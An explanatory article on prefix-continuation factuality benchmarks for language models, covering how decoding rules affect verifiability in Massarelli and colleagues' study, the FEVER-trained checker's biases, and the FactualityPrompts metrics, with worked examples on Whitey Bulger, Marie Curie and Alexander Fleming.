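# Prefix-continuation benchmarks for factuality: completing Wikipedia and news openings and scoring the result against sources

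## What a prefix-continuation test is

A prefix-continuation test measures how accurate a language model is when it writes about the real world. The tester gives the model the opening of an existing text, usually an encyclopedia article or a news story, and checks what the model writes next. The opening is the *prefix*, the model's text is the *continuation*, and the text that followed in the source is the *original continuation*. Researchers were running these tests by 2019, on models that could do little except continue a text. They still use them in 2026, mostly on models not yet trained to follow instructions.

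One prefix in Massarelli, Petroni and colleagues (2019), *How Decoding Strategies Affect the Verifiability of Generated Text*, comes from the Wikipedia article on the Boston gangster James "Whitey" Bulger. It gives his name and dates and identifies him as an FBI informant who led the Winter Hill Gang in Somerville, Massachusetts. A model with 1.4 billion parameters continued, "He was a fugitive for 16 years before his arrest in 2011." This is true, since Bulger went into hiding in December 1994 and the FBI caught him in California in June 2011. The continuation also gave his 2013 sentence, two life terms plus five years, but added that he "was released in 2014". He was never released, and other inmates beat him to death in a federal prison in West Virginia in October 2018.

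### From article to score

The test designer first chooses the corpus that supplies the prefixes. Massarelli and colleagues used the most visited Wikipedia pages, which favours subjects that any large web crawl will cover well. The designer then decides how much text to give the model. The Bulger prefix is a title plus one sentence; other designs use half a sentence or several sentences. A short prefix barely limits the subject, so two models may write about different things. A longer one narrows the subject but may also reveal facts that the test was meant to probe.

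In one version of the test, the model continues the prefix up to a fixed length. In the other, the tester supplies several possible next sentences and records which one has the highest probability under the model. *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* (2023) describes a test of the second kind, called FACTOR, with one true sentence and three false ones per item.

Scoring text that a model writes freely takes extra work that multiple-choice tests avoid. Much of the text is opinion or chat that no reference could confirm or refute, so some designs filter it first. *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (Lee, Ping and colleagues, 2022) gives "I like eating apples!" as an example of a sentence to leave out. Other sentences make factual claims but are hard to check out of context. Another continuation of the Bulger prefix contains the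 sentence "He died in federal prison in West Virginia on Tuesday". The day is right, since 30 October 2018 was a Tuesday, but the sentence gives no date and reads like a line from a news report. A checker who sees it alone also can't tell who "he" is, so testers often replace pronouns with names before checking.

The tester then checks the statements in the continuation against a *reference corpus*, the text that counts as evidence, which may be just the article the prefix came from or all of Wikipedia. A person or a program finds the relevant passage and judges whether it *supports* the statement, *refutes* it, or leaves it *unverifiable*. In the Bulger example, the sentence about his sentencing gets the year, the punishment and the number of murders right and is wrong only about the release, so a single verdict on the sentence would ignore either the error or the correct details. Some later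 methods therefore break the text into *claims*, single statements that a checker can judge one at a time.

The last step is to turn the verdicts into a score, which depends on whether unsettled sentences count. Suppose a model writes five sentences, and the reference supports two, refutes one and leaves two unsettled. The model scores 40 per cent if all five count, and 67 per cent if only the three settled ones do. A model that writes vaguely can score well by the second method while telling the reader very little.

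### How a model turns a prefix into text

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

The model writes by adding one token to the text, computing the probabilities again, and repeating. A *base model* is trained only on this prediction task. An *instruction-trained model* is a base model that developers have trained further on requests and good responses, so that it answers a question, whereas a base model might continue with another question.

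The probabilities alone do not fix what the model writes. That takes a *decoding rule*, a procedure for picking tokens. *Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable one. *Nucleus sampling*, also called top-p sampling, draws at random from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold p, after rescaling them to sum to one. (A relative, top-k sampling, draws from a fixed number of top candidates; it produced the fugitive sentence and the false release.)

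A factuality score depends on the decoding rule as well as the model. Suppose that after "the FBI arrested Bulger in" a model gives the correct answer, "2011", a probability of 0.6, "1995" 0.2 and "Boston" 0.1, where each is one token and the rest of the probability is spread thinly over other tokens. Greedy decoding always selects "2011". Nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 keeps all three tokens and selects "2011" in two draws out of three on average, so the error rate is higher even though the model's knowledge is the same.

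*Beam search* keeps several partial texts at once, extends each of them, and retains those with the highest total probability. Greedy decoding is the special case with one partial text. Beam search tends to work badly for long free text. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, gave GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, a mock news opening about unicorns in the Andes and ran a beam search with 32 partial texts. Within one sentence, the output kept repeating the name of a Mexican university. They found that each repetition of a phrase raises the probability of the next. Sampling from the full range of tokens instead produced gibberish about Bolivian cattle. Bulger's case shows milder repetition under beam search, where the fifth sentence is an exact copy of the first.

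*Perplexity* measures how poorly a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a perplexity of 10 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Testers use perplexity as a rough gauge of fluency, but lower is not always better for generated text, because repetitive text has very low perplexity. Holtzman and colleagues argue that a good decoding rule should produce text about as predictable as human writing.

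Many designs reach the verdict with an *entailment model*, a classifier that reads two texts and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or leaves it open. If the first is "Bulger died in prison in 2018, five years into a life sentence", the model should label "Bulger was released in 2014" a contradiction and "Bulger hated his nickname" open. The classifier uses only the passage it receives, so a badly chosen passage makes the verdict unreliable. Newer designs often use an *LLM judge*, a large language model that receives the text, the evidence and written instructions for deciding.

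### Three meanings of "factual"

Papers on these tests use "factual" for three different properties of a statement: being true, being supported by the reference, and agreeing with the original continuation. These are easy to confuse because a statement often has all three.

"Bulger is serving two life sentences in Florida" has been false since his death, but a copy of Wikipedia saved in early September 2018, when he was in a federal prison there, would support it. "Bulger trained as a mechanic in the Air Force" is true, but a reference containing only an article's opening paragraphs would not support it if his military service comes later. For the third meaning, the model's sentence about 16 years as a fugitive is true and the full article supports it, but it would match nothing in the article's next sentence if that sentence told how an FBI agent warned Bulger of a coming indictment.

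Lee and colleagues explicitly define factuality as the second property, agreement with a given source of knowledge, which in their case is Wikipedia. The checker in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) also uses only Wikipedia, and it has only two labels. It marks a claim as unsupported if Wikipedia contradicts it or if it finds no evidence, so a true but obscure claim gets the same label as a false one. FACTOR treats the original continuation as the correct answer. This is safer than it sounds, because the rival sentences contain deliberate errors and the model cannot switch to another subject.

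Free writing needs a looser standard. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) give an LLM judge the original continuation as its main reference but also let it rely on general knowledge. Only a clearly false, impossible or contradictory statement counts as a definite hallucination, the field's word for invented content. This standard comes closest to the first meaning, but it is more lenient toward small inventions. A minor made-up detail about Bulger's childhood would fail the Wikipedia-only check, while the judge would probably call it at most a "possible" hallucination. The same text can therefore get quite different scores even if neither checker makes a mistake.

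### Why researchers start from a prefix

The main reason to use a prefix is that a base model can continue a text without instructions. Developers want to know what a model has learned before the later training that makes it usable, and questions are awkward for this. *DataOrchestra* (2026), a study of how to select training text, ranks ready-made answers by their probability because newly trained models follow instructions poorly. Another standard remedy is to put a few solved examples before the question, as *AFCS* (2026) does to test how well models absorb facts from synthetic training text. A prefix needs no examples either, and it tests connected writing, where a model has to select which facts to include.

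Prefixes are also natural text, and they are easy to collect because a script can cut a hundred thousand of them from a corpus without anyone writing a question. Each comes with its original continuation, so the tester has at least one reference for what could properly follow. Tan and colleagues warn against expecting an exact match, since the source itself may be poor or wrong.

These advantages weaken with instruction-trained models, which usually have to be told to continue. Quaremba, Black and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini extend unfinished English paragraphs for *TSM-Bench*, a benchmark for detecting machine-written text on Wikipedia. Guided by little more than the article and section titles, the model produced text that shared almost no wording with the human paragraph, scoring about zero on BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences. Adding retrieved passages and questions about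 the missing content raised the score to 0.25. Low overlap is weak evidence about truth, because it mostly reflects how many ways a paragraph can continue.

A continuation test of a base model may not predict how its chat version will do. Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, had models complete sentences such as "The total area of Vygozero is". On 100 such items, the base version of Google's Gemma 3 27B got 88 per cent right. The instruction-trained version got 59 per cent when asked in chat and 58 per cent when given the same kind of unfinished sentence, so the unfamiliar format does not explain the gap. These scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked each model's best wording on the same 100 items. The loss also varies with the training, and was only 8 points for the older Gemma 2 27B.

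### Related tests

Khalil and Mourad's items follow an older and simpler design, one-slot completion, in which the model fills in a single fact. A widely used example is WikiFact, part of the large test suite *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM, 2022). WikiFact covers 86 relations, such as "capital" or "place of birth", from Wikidata, a database of facts linked to Wikipedia. Each relation has a template and 1,000 sampled facts. Given "The capital of France is", the model should produce "Paris". It scores if its top prediction is correct or, under a looser measure, if any of its top five predictions is. Any accepted name for a correct answer counts.

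This makes checking nearly automatic, but only one kind of answer counts. The template for place of death is "[X] died in", so a model that completed "Whitey Bulger died in" with "2018" would score zero even though the sentence is true. WikiFact also doesn't measure factuality over a whole paragraph, where the model chooses its own facts and may build on its own mistakes.

At the other extreme, biography requests give the model little more than a person's name, and there is no original continuation to compare with the output. The FActScore benchmark of 2023, for example, has models write about a named person and checks each claim in the result.

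Tests of verbatim memorisation look almost identical to prefix-continuation tests. The tester gives the model the opening of a document from its training data and measures how much of the rest the model reproduces word for word. An exact copy is the problem a memorisation test is designed to detect, but it would normally get full marks on a factuality test. Wikipedia is in the training data of most models, so a good factuality score on Wikipedia prefixes may partly result from copying.

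The closest precedent for the later factuality tests is *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), which measured offensive language. The researchers took 100,000 sentences from web pages linked on Reddit, in equal numbers from four bands of toxicity, and cut each in half. They had five models continue each first half 25 times, using nucleus sampling at p = 0.9 and at most 20 new tokens, and scored the continuations with Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier. GPT-3 wrote at least one toxic continuation among the 25 for 87 per cent of the toxic prompts and half of the harmless ones.

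Lee and colleagues applied this set-up to factuality, using true and false openings instead of harmless and toxic ones. The scoring was harder to adapt, because a toxicity classifier needs only the continuation, whereas you can't tell from the words "was released in 2014" alone that they are false.

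## Checking each generated sentence with an automatic fact-checker

Massarelli and colleagues released the study behind the Bulger examples in 2019 and published it in November 2020 in the Findings of EMNLP, a companion volume to a large language-processing conference. It set the pattern for much of the later work. They held the model fixed and tested whether the decoding rule changes how much of the generated text agrees with Wikipedia. Checking every continuation by hand would have been impractical, so they used an automatic fact-checker for most of the work and then had people check a sample.

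### Models, prefixes and settings

Each prefix was the title and first sentence of a Wikipedia page, taken from the 1,000 most visited pages of 2017 and the 1,000 most visited of 2018. The researchers trained their own models, with 124 million, 354 million and 1.4 billion parameters, mainly on CC-News, a large collection of news articles from the web. CC-News doesn't deliberately include Wikipedia, which reduces the risk that a model would simply reproduce the article.

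The model generated 256 tokens for each prefix, and the researchers ran the checker on the first five sentences. They counted each sentence as one claim, although they knew some contain several, because they did not want errors from an automatic claim-splitter to affect their results.

They tried a range of settings for each decoding rule on separate validation prefixes and kept the best one. For top-k sampling this was k = 2, which allows only the two most probable tokens. For nucleus sampling it was p = 0.4. Both are much less random than the p = 0.9 common in other work, so the study compares beam search with sampling of fairly low randomness.

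### A checker trained on FEVER

The checker was trained on FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification), a collection of 185,445 short claims from Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018). Annotators wrote single-fact claims from sentences in the introductions of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages, then altered many of the claims, for instance by negating them or swapping one person or place for another. Annotators who had not seen a claim's original sentence then labelled it as supported, refuted or "not enough info". For supported and refuted claims, they also recorded the sentences that justified the label. All the evidence came from page introductions in a June 2017 copy of Wikipedia.

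Stammbach and Neumann (2019), in *Team DOMLIN*, describe the checker that Massarelli's group used. It works in three stages:

1. It sends every noun phrase in the claim to Wikipedia's search engine and collects up to seven pages.
2. A classifier scores the sentences on those pages. Where a sentence looks relevant, a second classifier follows the page's links and scores the sentences it finds there, since some claims need two pieces of evidence. The five best sentences go forward.
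3. An entailment model reads the claim with the sentences that scored above a threshold and gives one of the three labels. If no sentence passes the threshold, the verdict is "not enough info" by default.

This worked fairly well on FEVER's own claims. When the system found evidence it rated as reliable, it correctly labelled 92.9 per cent of the supported claims and 77.4 per cent of the refuted ones. Its accuracy over all three labels on unseen test claims was 71.5 per cent.

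### Four ways to count

Massarelli and colleagues computed four scores from the verdicts. N is the number of sentences checked, S the number supported and R the number refuted. S′ and R′ are S and R with repeated sentences counted once.

Supports per generation (SPG) = S / N

Supports per verified (SPV) = S / (S + R)

Unique supports per generation (USPG) = S′ / N

Unique supports per verified (USPV) = S′ / (S′ + R′)

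The two "per generation" scores measure how much supported material the text contains, so they work like recall. The two "per verified" scores leave out the unsettled sentences and work like precision.

Suppose a model continues an article on Marie Curie with these five sentences:

| Sentence | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Curie was born in Warsaw. | supported |
| Curie shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903. | supported |
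| Curie was born in Warsaw. | supported |
| Curie died in 1944. | refuted (she died in 1934) |
| Curie disliked the paintings of Monet. | unverifiable |

Here S is 3 and R is 1, so SPG is 3/5, or 60 per cent, and SPV is 3/4, or 75 per cent. Counting the Warsaw sentence only once lowers USPG to 2/5, or 40 per cent, and USPV to 2/3, or 67 per cent. A model that wrote the Warsaw sentence five times would get 100 per cent on SPG, SPV and USPV, but only 20 per cent on USPG, because the text contains a single fact.

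### Beam search is more accurate and more repetitive

The checker marked 25.5 per cent of the sentences from beam search as supported, compared with 13.0 per cent of those from top-k sampling. This is likely because sampling sometimes picks a less probable name or date, as in the example of Bulger's arrest, and the risk grows as k or p increases. Sentences with a higher average log-probability under the model were also more likely to be supported.

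The drawback of beam search was repetition. On the validation prefixes, the smallest model wrote an average of only 2.14 distinct sentences out of five with a beam of 15 partial texts, and narrowing the beam to 6 raised that only to 2.20. Top-k sampling gave 4.63 at k = 2 and 4.98 at k = 100. Holtzman and colleagues similarly found that the number of distinct three-word sequences stayed flat, and far below the human level, however wide they made the beam.

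Some of the repeated text came from the prefix. Given a prefix about Princess Margaret, the sister of Elizabeth II, beam search repeatedly copied the prefix's sentence. Massarelli's group picked this example because it was extreme, but it shows a weakness of SPG. Every copy is a true sentence from Wikipedia, so an accurate checker must mark it as supported even though the model has added nothing.

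In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured how repeating a sentence makes a model more likely to repeat it again. They pasted the same sentence into a model's context up to 100 times and tracked the probability of its tokens. A single earlier copy raised the probability in more than 90 per cent of cases. The probability rose fastest for sentences that were probable to begin with, which are the sentences that greedy decoding and beam search produce. In a standard corpus of Wikipedia articles, only 0.02 per cent of sentences repeat the previous one.

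*Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) cites earlier work which also found that beam search tends to be more factual than random sampling, in this case when writing summaries. However, according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), developers of conversational and creative systems have largely abandoned beam search, partly because its output lacks variety.

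Loops are still a problem for greedy decoding. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) note in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* that loops became less severe as models grew and instruction data improved, then came back in models that write out long chains of reasoning. On competition mathematics problems, one model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 30 per cent of its greedy responses, compared with 4 per cent for its larger teacher model.

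### Delayed beam search and phrase blocking

Massarelli and colleagues proposed a compromise, *delayed beam search*, in which the model samples the beginning of each sentence and completes it with beam search. The best version sampled one token from the 100 most probable and continued with a beam of 6. One random word is often enough to change the topic. In the Bulger continuation, the sampled openings "He", "Born" and "After" led to sentences about his years in hiding, his birth and his supposed war service.

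The result had almost twice as many distinct four-word sequences as beam search, with similar scores on the two unique metrics. Sampling more tokens before switching to beam search lowered the number of distinct supported sentences towards the top-k level. The method does not prevent errors. For example, the sentence beginning with "After" put Bulger in the US Navy during the Second World War, when he was a child. Lee and colleagues later pursued the same aim with factual-nucleus sampling, which adjusts the randomness while the model writes.

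A cruder remedy is to forbid the model from repeating any sequence of n tokens. A small n hurt accuracy because the ban forced the model to use improbable wording. Setting n = 20 gave the best USPG of any method in the automatic evaluation, but the check by human readers did not confirm this result.

### Training on Wikipedia did not help

The researchers also trained the smallest model on four different corpora: Wikipedia, books, web pages linked from Reddit, and CC-News. The CC-News model generated the most distinct supported sentences under every decoding rule. The Wikipedia model had the lowest perplexity, 8.31 against 12.23 for the CC-News model, and its training data probably contained every prefix in the test, which was built from Wikipedia. But it scored poorly on USPG under every rule, mainly because it tended to imitate Wikipedia's list pages by producing endless lists of names,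 which the checker could not verify.

This finding is a useful warning about perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts its corpus, including the lists. It is weaker evidence on whether Wikipedia is good training material, because it comes from one model with 124 million parameters, and a larger model might have handled the lists better.

### What human annotators found

For the human evaluation, Massarelli and colleagues drew 200 prefixes at random from the test set and took the continuations from five decoding rules. Five annotators judged each sentence. They agreed reasonably well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.66, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed least on "not enough info". When that was the majority label, an average of 65 per cent of annotators chose it, compared with 81 per cent for "supported".

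The human labels gave these results, in per cent:

| Decoding rule | Repeated sentences | SPG | SPV | USPG | USPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k sampling | 16.0 | 27.2 | 41.4 | 20.1 | 41.2 |
| Greedy decoding | 35.6 | 32.5 | 42.2 | 17.6 | 41.8 |
| Beam search | 38.7 | 44.6 | 64.6 | 20.1 | 65.1 |
| Delayed beam search | 25.0 | 35.4 | 50.2 | 23.3 | 50.7 |
| Beam search with blocking | 31.6 | 38.2 | 56.9 | 19.7 | 58.1 |

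Beam search still has a large lead over top-k sampling on SPG, but the two tie at 20.1 per cent when repeated sentences are counted only once. With five sentences per text, that is about one distinct supported sentence each. Calculating from USPG and USPV gives about 1.4 distinct refuted sentences per text for top-k sampling and about 0.5 for beam search. Beam search therefore did not supply more facts, but repeated itself where top-k sampling often made mistakes.

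Greedy decoding involves no randomness, yet its precision was no better than that of top-k sampling, and it produced the fewest distinct supported sentences of any method. Keeping several partial texts during decoding seems to matter as much as avoiding randomness.

Under human labels, phrase blocking fell from first place on USPG to fourth of the five methods, and delayed beam search led. Phrase blocking fell because the annotators had a label for repeated sentences. Plain beam search had copied its first Bulger sentence exactly. With phrase blocking, it repeated the sentence with "until" changed to "before", which satisfies a ban on repeated word sequences but tells the reader nothing new. An automatic count of distinct sentences would count the reworded sentence as a new fact, even though a person would recognize it as a repeat.

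### How the checker distorted the scores

The checker correctly labelled only 45.66 per cent of the sentences that annotators had marked as supported and 5.78 per cent of those they had marked as refuted. Its "supported" verdicts matched the annotators' labels 80.89 per cent of the time, but its "refuted" verdicts matched only 52.69 per cent of the time.

These errors lowered SPG and raised SPV. Missed support lowers SPG, which was 25.5 per cent for beam search and 13.0 for top-k sampling under the automatic checker, but 44.6 and 27.2 under human labels. Missed refutations raise SPV because a false sentence that the checker can neither support nor refute drops out of the calculation. In the invented Curie text, overlooking the wrong date of death would raise SPV from 75 to 100 per cent. In the study, top-k sampling had an SPV of about 70 per cent under the automatic checker and 41 per cent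 under human labels, so anyone relying on the automatic figure would have wrongly concluded that most of its checkable sentences were true.

The checker handled FEVER's claims fairly well but did badly here because the models' sentences were much more complex. FEVER's claims averaged 9.4 tokens and named their subject directly, since Thorne and colleagues' guidelines ruled out pronouns. The smallest model's sentences averaged 19 to 29 tokens, depending on the decoding rule, and contained two or three named entities each. A longer sentence gives the checker more facts to confirm at once and more chances to retrieve the wrong page.

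FEVER's labelling policy may also have discouraged refutations. Annotators were told to mark "Shakira is Canadian" as "not enough info" even if the evidence described her as a Colombian singer, since a person can hold two nationalities. Language models often make similar errors, stating a wrong attribute that the reference doesn't explicitly contradict. A checker trained on FEVER's labels would tend to mark these errors "not enough info" instead of refuting them.

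Another problem is that FEVER's claims contain cues to their own labels. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, found that classifiers which saw only the claim came close to the best systems that used evidence. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that a claim-only classifier was right 61.5 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing and 88.9 per cent for a classifier with evidence. The cues come from the way annotators altered the claims. A language model's false sentences may not contain the same cues, so a checker that relies on them would be less accurate on those sentences. Schuster's group found that FEVER-trained models lost much of their accuracy on a test set without the cues.

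*The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2019 contest in which teams wrote new claims designed to defeat automatic fact-checkers. One system, DOMLIN, scored 68.46 per cent on ordinary claims and 35.82 per cent on the adversarial ones, where a correct answer required both the right label and the right evidence. On 44 claims that one team generated with a modified GPT-2, the eight competing systems chose the right label 40.6 per cent of the time on average. The set is small and the claims were meant to be hard, but they were closer to a model's free writing than FEVER's own claims were.

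### Whether the rankings survive

Massarelli and colleagues also ran the checker on real Wikipedia text. It marked only 36.6 per cent of the sentences as supported, although nearly all of them should have passed because Wikipedia was the reference. A score of 25.5 per cent for beam search therefore doesn't mean that a quarter of its sentences were true, and people judged 44.6 per cent of them to be supported. Dividing the score by 36.6 per cent wouldn't correct it, because the share of supported sentences that the checker misses varies with the kind of text.

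A ranking can still be right when every score in it is wrong, provided the checker's errors affect the competitors about equally. For beam search and top-k sampling that was roughly true, and the order on SPG was the same under both kinds of label. The size of the gap was less reliable. The automatic score for beam search was 57 per cent of the human one, while for top-k sampling it was 48 per cent, so the checker made the lead look larger than it was. (The comparison is approximate, as the human sample covered only 200 prefixes.)

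The probable cause is overlap in wording. On a standard measure of shared vocabulary, the smallest model's beam-search text scored 569 against the source page, while its top-k text scored 260. The checker finds evidence more easily when a sentence resembles Wikipedia, and the researchers noted that it is biased towards such text. This bias can especially affect comparisons of decoding rules, because the rules change the wording as well as the facts. The choice of pages also affects the scores, as randomly selected pages gave lower SPG and USPG than popular ones.

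DOMLIN's main fault on generated text was leaving too much unsettled, but newer checkers make different mistakes. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model with 9 billion parameters on 100 FEVER claims. The model got 81 per cent right when it searched a small store of relevant passages and 62 per cent when it searched all of Wikipedia. Nearly all the loss came from claims that Wikipedia cannot settle. When it searched all of Wikipedia, the model was right on 56 of the 66 claims that had a definite answer but on only 6 of the 34 that did not, because it found related pages and gave a verdict anyway.

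Language models used as checkers can also still be too cautious. When Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten models the same prepared evidence for claims from FEVER and two other collections, the models returned "not enough info" for between 8 and 38 per cent of the claims that had a definite answer. Two such checkers could give the same continuation quite different SPG scores, so a comparison between the models that write the continuations needs the same checker throughout.

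## Counting unsupported names and entailed sentences: FactualityPrompts

FactualityPrompts, a benchmark published by Lee and colleagues in 2022, uses openings whose Wikipedia pages are already known. This avoids much of the risk that a fact-checker searching all of Wikipedia will open the wrong page. The benchmark also replaces the three-way verdict with two simpler scores. *Named-entity error* is the share of names in a continuation that are missing from the page, and the *entailment ratio* is the share of continuations that the page implies.

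### True and false openings

The prefixes are claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset also used to train Massarelli's checker. Lee and colleagues took 8,000 supported claims as true prefixes and 8,000 refuted claims as false ones, leaving out claims too short to give a model context. The prefixes average under ten tokens. One true prefix is the claim that Leonardo DiCaprio had a supporting role in *What's Eating Gilbert Grape*, and one false prefix is the claim that *Modern Family* is solely a Dutch sitcom. The false prefixes imitate real use, where people often type things that are wrong.

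The labels are fairly reliable. When Thorne and colleagues rechecked 227 FEVER claims, they found only four with the wrong label. The count of 8,000 must include repeats or claims from elsewhere. Lee and colleagues say they used FEVER's validation set, but Thorne's group lists 3,333 supported claims in that split and another 3,333 in the test split.

A FEVER claim is not the opening of any article, so it has no original continuation. Annotators wrote the claims for fact-checking, and some make very odd openings, such as "Minos had a wife and he was Greek" or "San Francisco is the location of a bridge." Such prompts provide a subject but little indication of what kind of text should follow.

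### Choosing what to check

The models wrote up to 150 tokens per prefix, but the released evaluation code computes the two factuality scores from only the first sentence, according to *REAL Sampling* (Chang, Peng and colleagues, 2024), a study of a later decoding rule. The study also scored three sentences per continuation and found similar trends, so checking only the first probably has little effect on comparisons between decoding rules.

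A filter then removes sentences that seem to contain nothing to check. It drops any sentence that has no named entity, contains "I", "we" or "us", or includes a question mark. These rules are easy to apply but also remove some factual claims. In one continuation about Andy Warhol, the largest model generated the sentence "He had a nervous stomach." The filter would remove this biographical claim because it contains no named entity.

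Named-entity error is measured against the whole Wikipedia page that FEVER's annotators linked to the claim. The code released by Lee and colleagues uses pages from KILT, a processed copy of Wikipedia.

The entailment ratio needs shorter evidence, because only a few sentences on a page bear on any one statement. Lee and colleagues selected one sentence by each of two methods:

- TF-IDF represents a sentence by its words and gives rare words more weight than common ones. The method picks the page sentence whose weighted words best match the continuation.
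- SentenceTransformer, a neural network, turns each sentence into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. Sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers, and the method picks the closest match.

TF-IDF is good at finding an exact name or date but can miss a paraphrase. Embeddings handle paraphrase better, though they may select a sentence on the right topic that lacks the relevant detail. Using both raises the chance that at least one useful sentence reaches the entailment model.

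### How the scores work

The two formulas are:

Named-entity error = names missing from the page / all names in the continuation

Entailment ratio = continuations that the evidence implies / all continuations checked

"Names" here means anything that spaCy, a standard language-processing tool, tags as a named entity, including dates. Lee and colleagues adapted the first score, named-entity error, from research on automatic summaries. The survey *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (2022) describes the original as a precision score, the share of names in a summary that match the source document. Named-entity error is one minus that share.

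A partial match is enough, so "Obama" matches "Barack Hussein Obama II", but words such as "the" do not count. This rule handles shortened names well but misses some errors. "Michelle Obama" would pass on a page that mentioned only Barack Obama, and "4 May 1961" could pass on a page that contained "4 August 1961".

Lee and colleagues calculated the entailment ratio using a publicly available entailment model based on the language model RoBERTa. A continuation scores only if the model classifies it as implied by the evidence. The measure is strict because continuations that the evidence neither implies nor contradicts count as failures, just as contradicted ones do. *Factuality of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, points out that both scores also depend on having the right document.

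An invented example shows how the scores can go wrong. Suppose the prefix is "Alexander Fleming was a Scottish physician" and the page contains only these three sentences:

- Fleming was born in Ayrshire in 1881.
- Fleming discovered penicillin in London in 1928.
- Fleming shared the 1945 Nobel Prize with Howard Florey and Ernst Chain.

In this example, a model continues the prompt with the four sentences below. We count each sentence as a separate continuation in the entailment ratio and assume that the entailment model makes no mistakes.

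| Sentence | True? | Names missing from the page | Implied by the page? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleming was born in Ayrshire in 1881. | yes | none | yes |
| Fleming married Sarah McElroy in 1915. | yes | Sarah McElroy, 1915 | no |
| Howard Florey discovered penicillin in London in 1928. | no | none | no |
| I admire his patience. | opinion | removed by the filter | removed by the filter |

The three remaining sentences contain eight different names and dates: Fleming, Ayrshire, 1881, Sarah McElroy, 1915, Howard Florey, London and 1928. Two are missing from the page, so the named-entity error is 2/8, or 25 per cent. The page implies one of the three sentences, so the entailment ratio is 33 per cent.

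All of the named-entity error comes from a true sentence. Fleming married Sarah McElroy in 1915, but this short page doesn't mention it. *Hallucinated but Factual!* (2021), a paper on summaries, calls such cases "factual hallucinations", meaning names that are correct but cannot be inferred from the source. The false sentence about Florey adds no named-entity error, since every name in it is on the page. *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* classes this kind of mistake as a relation-level error, which a count of names cannot detect.

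Deleting the true sentence about the marriage would reduce named-entity error to zero and raise the entailment ratio to 50 per cent, even though the share of true sentences would drop from two thirds to a half. A model can therefore improve both scores by writing only about what the page covers.

### Agreement with human readers

To test the scores, Lee and colleagues collected human labels for 200 continuations. Annotators searched Wikipedia for support and labelled each continuation factual if they found it and non-factual if they didn't. One annotator, a member of the research team, spent a long time on each text. The other two were paid workers from the platform Appen.

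The entailment ratio correlated with the researcher's labels at 0.81, and named-entity error at −0.77 (negative because less error is better). With the majority vote of all three annotators, the correlations were only 0.47 and −0.46. The researcher's label was one of the three votes, so the majority differed from it only when both workers disagreed with the researcher. That must have happened fairly often to lower the correlations so much.

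The workers may have been less careful, since this kind of checking is slow and difficult. But the researcher knew how the scores worked and may have settled borderline cases the way the scores would. The higher correlation probably overstates how well the scores match an independent reader's judgments. Even a perfect match would only have shown that the scores measure agreement with Wikipedia, rather than whether the text is true.

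Kang, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2024), in *Comparing Hallucination Detection Methods for Multilingual Generation*, tested similar scores on different text. They asked BLOOMZ-mt, a multilingual model, for biographies of people with Wikipedia pages. They read samples in English and Chinese and recorded what share of the facts in each sentence the page supported. An entailment score correlated with that share at 0.49, close to Lee's majority-vote figure. The share of names that appeared on the page correlated with it at 0.17, which was not statistically significant. The two kinds of score were also almost uncorrelated with each other.

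Chang and colleagues' results also suggest that the entailment ratio is the better guide when it disagrees with named-entity error. They compared ordinary nucleus sampling with contrastive decoding, which prefers tokens that a large model rates much higher than a small one does. Human readers gave contrastive decoding an average of 2.47 out of 5 for factuality and nucleus sampling 2.15. The entailment ratio also rose, from 7.9 to 9.4 per cent, but named-entity error barely changed (40.2 and 40.0 per cent). This is modest evidence, as there were only 100 prefixes and the correlation between two readers' factuality scores was just 0.37.

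### Larger models did better

Lee and colleagues tested five models that Nvidia had trained on the same corpus. These were the results for true prefixes, in per cent, with nucleus sampling at p = 0.9 and with greedy decoding:

| Parameters | Named-entity error, nucleus | Named-entity error, greedy | Entailment ratio, nucleus | Entailment ratio, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 63.69 | 48.55 | 0.94 | 8.36 |
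| 357 million | 56.70 | 43.04 | 2.01 | 14.25 |
| 1.3 billion | 52.42 | 39.87 | 2.93 | 12.91 |
| 8.3 billion | 40.59 | 28.06 | 7.07 | 22.80 |
| 530 billion | 33.30 | 20.85 | 11.80 | 31.94 |

Named-entity error fell with every increase in model size. The entailment ratio rose, except for one small drop under greedy decoding between 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

This seemed to conflict with results on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, where larger models had done worse. Lee and colleagues explain that the two tests cover different kinds of knowledge. FactualityPrompts mostly tests specific facts about people, places and works, and a larger model can store more of them. TruthfulQA tests misconceptions, which a model may learn from the same web pages as the facts.

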